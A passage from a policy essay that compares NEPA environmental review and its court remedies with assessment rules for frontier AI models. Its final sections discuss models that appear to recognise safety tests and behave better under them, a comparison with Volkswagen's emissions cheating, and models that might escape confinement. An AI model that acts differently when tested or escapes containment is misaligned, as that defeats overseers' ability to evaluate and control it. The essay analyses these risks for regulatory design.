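Breyer sent the case back without making injunctions automatic. In May 1989 the trial judge halted development, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). Maine gave up the terminal in 1996, but the causeway is still there.

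Other judges had been more willing to let work continue. *NEPA Meets the Energy Crisis* (1978), an Environmental Law Reporter article, describes two D.C. Circuit rulings that found violations but did not stop the work. In one, the Interior Department had leased 410,000 acres of seabed in the Gulf of Alaska without considering stricter drilling rules. The court let the leases stand because the department could tighten those rules at any time. The department had also failed to consider a clause that would let it cancel a lease if drilling proved dangerous. The court said the government could still take the leases back by compulsory purchase, which the article calls unrealistic.

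The other ruling concerned a coal railway. Construction had gone so far that the court thought the line might already be an environmental fait accompli, partly because the Sierra Club had waited until just before the hearing to ask for a halt.

The reasoning about drilling rules is sound and applies to AI. A late assessment can still improve anything the regulator can change afterwards, such as how closely a company monitors the users of a model it runs as a service.

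### Alfalfa in 48 states

An approval is harder to correct once farmers have planted the crop across the country. In 2005 the Agriculture Department removed all restrictions on a variety of alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller Roundup. The department had authorised almost 300 field trials over eight years, but it wrote only the shorter environmental assessment. Over about the next two years, more than 3,000 farmers planted an estimated 220,000 acres, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). Two seed farms and several environmental groups sued, but they did not ask for a preliminary injunction while the case was pending.

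The trial judge accepted that the alfalfa was safe for people and livestock. But he found that the department had not properly examined whether the new gene would spread to ordinary and organic alfalfa, or whether weeds would become resistant to Roundup. He cancelled the decision, banned nearly all further planting, and barred the department from allowing even limited planting until it had written a full impact statement.

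The Supreme Court overturned the two bans by 7 votes to 1. A judge may not presume that a NEPA violation calls for an injunction, as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Determines No Presumption for Injunctive Relief in Environmental Cases* (2010) explains. The challengers must show irreparable injury that money cannot compensate for, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an injunction. Here the department might have allowed limited planting with precautions, such as minimum distances between fields, and the challengers could then have sued over that decision.

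Nobody had appealed the cancellation itself. Grossman points out in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* that the alfalfa therefore remained a regulated crop that farmers could not plant or sell. The department finished its impact statement that December and lifted all restrictions again in January 2011.

Of the remedy cases, this one is the most similar to publishing a model's weights, although no court has drawn that comparison. The cancellation stopped new planting, but it could not bring back pollen from fields already in flower. Similarly, cancelling a model's release could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

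### When disruption protects the project

Courts ordinarily cancelled an approval over a serious NEPA violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. But a court could leave the approval in place after weighing the seriousness of the error against the disruption that cancelling would cause. Danko and colleagues report that appeals courts considered remedies in three NEPA cases in 2025 and cancelled no approvals. In one of them, the D.C. Circuit declined to throw several gas projects "into disarray" over errors it considered repairable.

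Under this test, building before the required assessment weakens the case for enforcing the duty to assess, because the more a developer has built, the more disruption enforcement would cause.

The Supreme Court added another reason for restraint in *Seven County*, which mainly concerned the effects of separate projects. A project need not lose its approval over a flawed impact statement unless there is reason to believe that the agency might refuse the project after a fuller study (quoted in Hogan Lovells). In October, the D.C. Circuit (2025) accordingly sent the Utah railway back to its regulator without cancelling the approval.

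This test is hard to meet because an agency that has approved a project will seldom suggest that it might have refused. Breyer and the Supreme Court agreed that agencies rarely change their minds. Breyer concluded that judges should consider stopping the work early, while the Court concluded that cancelling the approval later would often achieve nothing except delay. The two positions are compatible if judges can act early, but the 2026 law now prevents that in a case based on NEPA alone.

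European law is stricter. Under *Wells*, the quarry ruling, a national authority must undo the consequences of a missing assessment, for example by suspending or revoking consent. Ireland did not properly assess the Derrybrien wind farm before construction, which set off a large landslide in 2003. In 2019 the European Court of Justice fined Ireland €5 million, plus €15,000 for each further day of delay. The Irish planning board refused consent in 2022, and the turbines stopped after some 16 years of operation. A late assessment can therefore stop a project that is already operating if the authority is able to refuse consent, but this one came too late to prevent the landslide.

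### What AI regulators can stop

AI regulators mostly have no approval to cancel, because no law requires a developer to get one. The powers they do have vary widely.

| Authority | During training and internal use | After release |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Little power over a model kept for research | It can demand safeguards, restrict a model, or order its withdrawal or recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
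| California, New York and Illinois | Mainly penalties for breaking reporting duties, or a company's own framework | The same, with no express power to withdraw a model |
| US government | No AI statute, but it can use other laws | Export controls, which it used against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| US government, if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after an auditor's warning | The same |

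The EU's law resembles the Alaskan statute in Breyer's comparison. Developers must reduce systemic risk as well as describe it, so the Commission can act on an assessment that arrives late. An order to withdraw a model would largely work if the model is offered as a service, but not if its weights have been published.

The American state laws are closer to NEPA. A late report exposes the developer to a penalty but does not by itself change what happens to the model. By Breyer's reasoning, early deadlines matter most under laws of this kind, but the state laws set almost no deadlines before release.

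A fixed penalty is also a weak substitute for the power to stop a release. Suppose launching a month early is worth $50 million (an invented figure) to a company. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would take 2% of that gain, even if the state caught every offender. A penalty that grew with each day of unassessed use, like the one the court imposed on Ireland, would at least give the company a reason to stop.

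### Do impact statements change decisions?

Nobody can observe what an agency would have decided without an impact statement, and no country has assigned reviews to projects at random. The evidence therefore consists mostly of case studies, surveys of officials and comparisons over time.

Matthew Cashmore and colleagues (2004), in *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness*, examined the research then available from several countries. They concluded that assessment had only a limited influence on whether authorities approved projects and how developers designed them, mainly because officials treated it as one more document to take into account. They also thought assessment might have useful indirect effects that nobody had measured.

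In 1987 the political scientist Paul Culhane published an audit of 239 predictions from 29 American environmental impact statements. Few were clearly wrong, largely because so many were too vague to be proved wrong. An AI developer could make an equally vague prediction, such as that a model "may show improved cyber capabilities". A useful assessment would predict a specific score on a named test.

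Individual cases show that a review can matter. In its 1999 impact statement for Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, the Energy Department considered what a wildfire might do to buildings that held radioactive material. The laboratory cleared trees around some of them. In May 2000 a wildfire burned thousands of acres of the site without setting fire to its nuclear facilities. Firefighters deserve much of the credit, and NEPA's defenders naturally choose their best examples, but the statement seems to have been of some use.

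The cases above mostly involve smaller changes. The Forest Service trimmed its plans for the Bitterroot forest, and the full study of alfalfa did not change the Agriculture Department's decision. This pattern fits Cashmore's conclusion and suggests that a mandatory AI assessment would change the conditions of a training run or release more often than it would prevent one.

Enforcement probably affects how hard agencies try. The first impact statements were often under ten pages long, according to *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025), and agencies became more thorough once courts let people sue and the White House issued clear rules. But length is a poor measure of quality. The statement for the Utah railway was more than 3,600 pages long, and defending it still took a Supreme Court ruling.

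### How long reviews take

Figures on delay depend heavily on which reviews are counted. The lightest level of review takes days or weeks, while an impact statement for an extraordinarily complex action may take three years rather than the usual limit of two (Clean Air Task Force, 2026). Full impact statements make up about 1% of reviews, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025).

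For that 1%, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports a median of 2.2 years for statements that agencies finished in 2024, 28% shorter than in 2020. Agencies completed only 39% of the statements from 2021 to 2024 within two years. Congress set the two-year limit in 2023, when many of those reviews were already under way, so taking longer did not always mean missing a deadline.

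The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, cites an older official average of 4.5 years. Averages are higher than medians because a few reviews take extremely long. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) notes that complex and unlucky projects can wait 15 years or more. The official figures cover only the time from an agency's public notice that it intends to write a statement to the final document, so they leave out earlier preparation and later lawsuits.

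### How often projects end up in court

Lawsuits are rare overall but common for some kinds of project. The Congressional Research Service gives a historical average of 100 to 150 NEPA cases a year, compared with more than 100,000 federal actions. By one estimate that Dobkin cites, opponents challenged 30.8% of the Forest Service's impact statements but only 1.9% of the Energy Department's. The median lawsuit lasted 23 months.

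Agencies usually win. Danko and colleagues counted 31 appeals in 2025 with a ruling on NEPA, of which agencies won 22, partly won six and lost three. For the period after *Seven County*, they report success in all but one of 13 cases, or 92%. But they left one of the 13 out of their statistics because the majority did not rule on NEPA. Agencies won 11 of the remaining 12, which also rounds to 92%, and partly won the other. The 11 wins include one case that has no label in their list but is counted as a win in the totals for each department.

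By subtraction, agencies won 11 of the 19 appeals decided earlier in the year, or 58%. *Seven County* may not explain the whole rise. If the ruling had made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, and the later challenges may have been weaker. A high success rate also doesn't show whether the reviews were good, since judges who defer more to agencies will uphold bad reviews along with good ones.

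### Delay or improvement?

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster construction, argues that the worst delays come from repetition. Its *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026) describes a cycle in which an agency reviews a project, opponents sue, a court cancels the approval, and the agency starts again. A Bloomberg Law opinion article, *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, estimates that a cancellation typically adds three years.

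The Utah railway supports this side. The regulator approved it in December 2021, and construction had still not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025, according to Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* (2025), a law firm's extracts from the opinion. Review can also slow projects that help the environment. New York's plan to charge drivers for entering lower Manhattan had an environmental assessment of nearly 4,000 pages, Dobkin notes, and New Jersey sued to require a full impact statement.

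Xuereb (2026), in *The Price of Speed*, replies that the costs of development remain under weaker review but fall on other people. Her main example is the oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969, a year before NEPA became law. Residents had objected to drilling for years, but the government approved Union Oil's platform without a hearing and let the company line its well with 239 feet of protective steel casing instead of the required 300. The well blew out, and more than three million gallons of oil escaped.

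Nobody can know whether an impact statement would have prevented the spill. The government chose to waive a safety rule, and an agency so determined to proceed might have waived it even after writing a statement. Still, the agency would have had to defend the platform in a public document to the people who lived near it, and the waiver would have been harder to grant quietly.

The Center for Progressive Reform adds that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. That may be true of the average project, and the Institute for Progress may also be right about large, contested ones. A frontier AI model would be a large, contested project, so averages over 100,000 routine actions are not very reassuring. But much of the worst delay comes from arguing in court over whether a study was good enough. An AI regulator could avoid most of that delay if it had to accept or reject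 each assessment by a fixed date and give its reasons.

Shortening the study itself is riskier. In 2025 the Interior Department created an emergency procedure for energy projects that allows 28 days for an impact statement. Kranz and Perls warn that if agencies shorten reviews and public comment too far, opponents may file more lawsuits, and projects may take longer than before.

### Developers are private

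Nobody has imposed a NEPA-style duty on a frontier AI developer, so the rest of the comparison depends on how well the analogy holds. The most obvious difference is that NEPA binds only federal agencies.

This objection affects how an AI law should be designed, but it does not invalidate the comparison. An AI law could require official permission for certain training runs or releases and attach the duty to assess to that decision, as European and Californian law do for private building projects. Or it could place the duty directly on the company, as the EU's AI Act does, and let a regulator intervene.

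A company has rights that an agency lacks, including free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated that right by requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to give a regulator the results of a hacking test should be easier to defend than a requirement to publish opinions on a disputed subject, but a developer could still sue.

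A more serious difference is that AI has few legal limits equivalent to those in environmental law. In *Seven County*, Justice Kavanaugh contrasted NEPA, which imposes no environmental limits, with laws such as the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts, which do. If an impact statement reveals that a factory would pollute a river illegally, those laws can stop the factory. A country that copied NEPA alone might have no law under which to act if an assessment showed that an AI model was dangerous. Anyone borrowing from environmental law should therefore include a power to refuse, or at least a duty to reduce serious risks.

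### Assessments contain secrets

Environmental review depends on agencies publishing drafts so that opponents can point out what is missing. But publishing a full assessment of a frontier model could cause the harm the assessment was supposed to prevent, because it might explain how to get past the model's safeguards, where the weights are stored, or which prompts produce instructions for making a pathogen.

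This problem has come up under NEPA with nuclear weapons. The Navy built a depot in Hawaii that could store them but would not reveal whether it intended to, because the answer was classified. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the Navy might have to write an impact statement for its own use but did not have to publish it. As a result, no court could check whether the Navy had written one.

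A secret assessment is therefore possible, but it loses the outside scrutiny that Judge Kleinfeld considered the main value of assessment. A developer could publish a summary and give the full version to a regulator and a few vetted experts. The experts should be able to say publicly that the summary is misleading without revealing confidential information. Companies would also label embarrassing results as dangerous to publish, so someone other than the company should decide what stays confidential.

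This would preserve the rule on timing, since secrecy doesn't affect when an assessment must be ready. But the public would contribute much less than it does to a highway review, where residents have local knowledge, such as where the river floods, that no review design can fully replace.

### Reviews take years and models take months

The median impact statement takes 2.2 years. If a developer produces a new generation of models every six months, it would produce four generations in that time. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra nearly ready within a month of launching GPT-6 Astra.

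Much of the time in environmental review goes to steps an AI assessor does not need, such as counting birds through a breeding season or waiting for several agencies to comment in turn. AI evaluators can run thousands of tests in a day, and under a programme-level assessment they would examine only what was new about each model. Two to four weeks is plausible for most models, though nobody has shown that it would be enough for the most capable ones. Some evidence takes longer to collect, particularly evidence about how a model behaves over months of real work.

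The objection does rule out copying one part of NEPA, its reliance on lawsuits. NEPA cases take a median of 23 months, so a case about a model's assessment would usually end after the model was obsolete. Even the 150 days that challengers now have to file suit may exceed the time between releases. An AI rule needs an official who can order a pause within hours and a court that can review the order within days. The company would need the fast review as much as the public needs the fast pause, because a mistaken pause of two months might use up most of a model's commercial life.

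### A rival abroad may not wait

If one country pauses AI development to assess safety, a less careful developer in another might take the lead, so the argument Anthropic made for dropping its promise to pause applies between countries too. Oregon doesn't face this problem when it studies a dam, because no other country is building a competing one.

American courts have heard a version of this argument. *NEPA Meets the Energy Crisis* describes a 1970s case over a base for Trident nuclear submarines, in which the court cited the importance of national defence in refusing to halt construction, but still required the Navy to complete its review. In the Gulf of Alaska case, the country's need for domestic oil likewise counted in favour of continuing. The courts required assessment but let the work continue in the meantime, a combination Breyer thought likely to make an assessment pointless.

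The strength of the argument depends on who would cause the harm that the assessment is meant to prevent. A foreign rival's progress would not have made OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face any more likely or any harder to avoid. Checking that a training run is confined protects outsiders from the developer's own mistakes, whatever happens elsewhere.

For misuse, however, delaying an American model prevents less harm if a foreign company will soon publish weights that are just as able to help novices make weapons. In the earlier worked example, which used invented numbers, an assessment before internal use prevented harm worth 10.8 and cost 5.9. If a rival would cause about 45% of that harm anyway, the net benefit disappears.

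Small delays can also accumulate. A review that adds three weeks to each of four model generations puts a company 12 weeks behind, unless the assessors do most of their work while training continues. OpenAI said the 2026 pauses delayed its work too, but it resumed within weeks and released further models.

So competition is a strong argument against long pauses by one country in a close race, and could defeat a rule that required them, but it is a weak argument against short, overlapping reviews. A country could also apply its rule to any model sold there, as the EU does, so that foreign developers would have to comply before selling there. That would not affect a rival with no interest in the market, such as a foreign military laboratory.

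### A river does not react to being tested

Some AI models may behave better in a safety test than in use, a problem that does not arise when a biologist counts salmon for a dam review. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models show signs of recognizing when they are being tested.

Regulators have dealt with products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 the American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some of those cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators kept testing cars, but the EU added measurements on ordinary roads, where a test would be harder for software to detect. The equivalent for AI is the small staff trial proposed earlier.

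The parallel with Volkswagen is imperfect because investigators could eventually find the code its engineers had written. A model's suspicion that it is being tested may have developed without anyone intending it, and may not be a separate component that investigators could find. A model might also learn to recognise the new kind of test.

This objection shows that one document, finished before the decision, cannot settle whether a model will behave well. Environmental agencies can often rely on such a document because a valley changes little while they study it. But the objection does not refute the rule that assessment should come before commitment. If anything, evidence that a model might hide its behaviour strengthens the case for checking early that it can be confined, because secure confinement works whether or not the model knows it is being tested. Even that check needs repeating,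 since a more capable model may find a way out that the last one missed.
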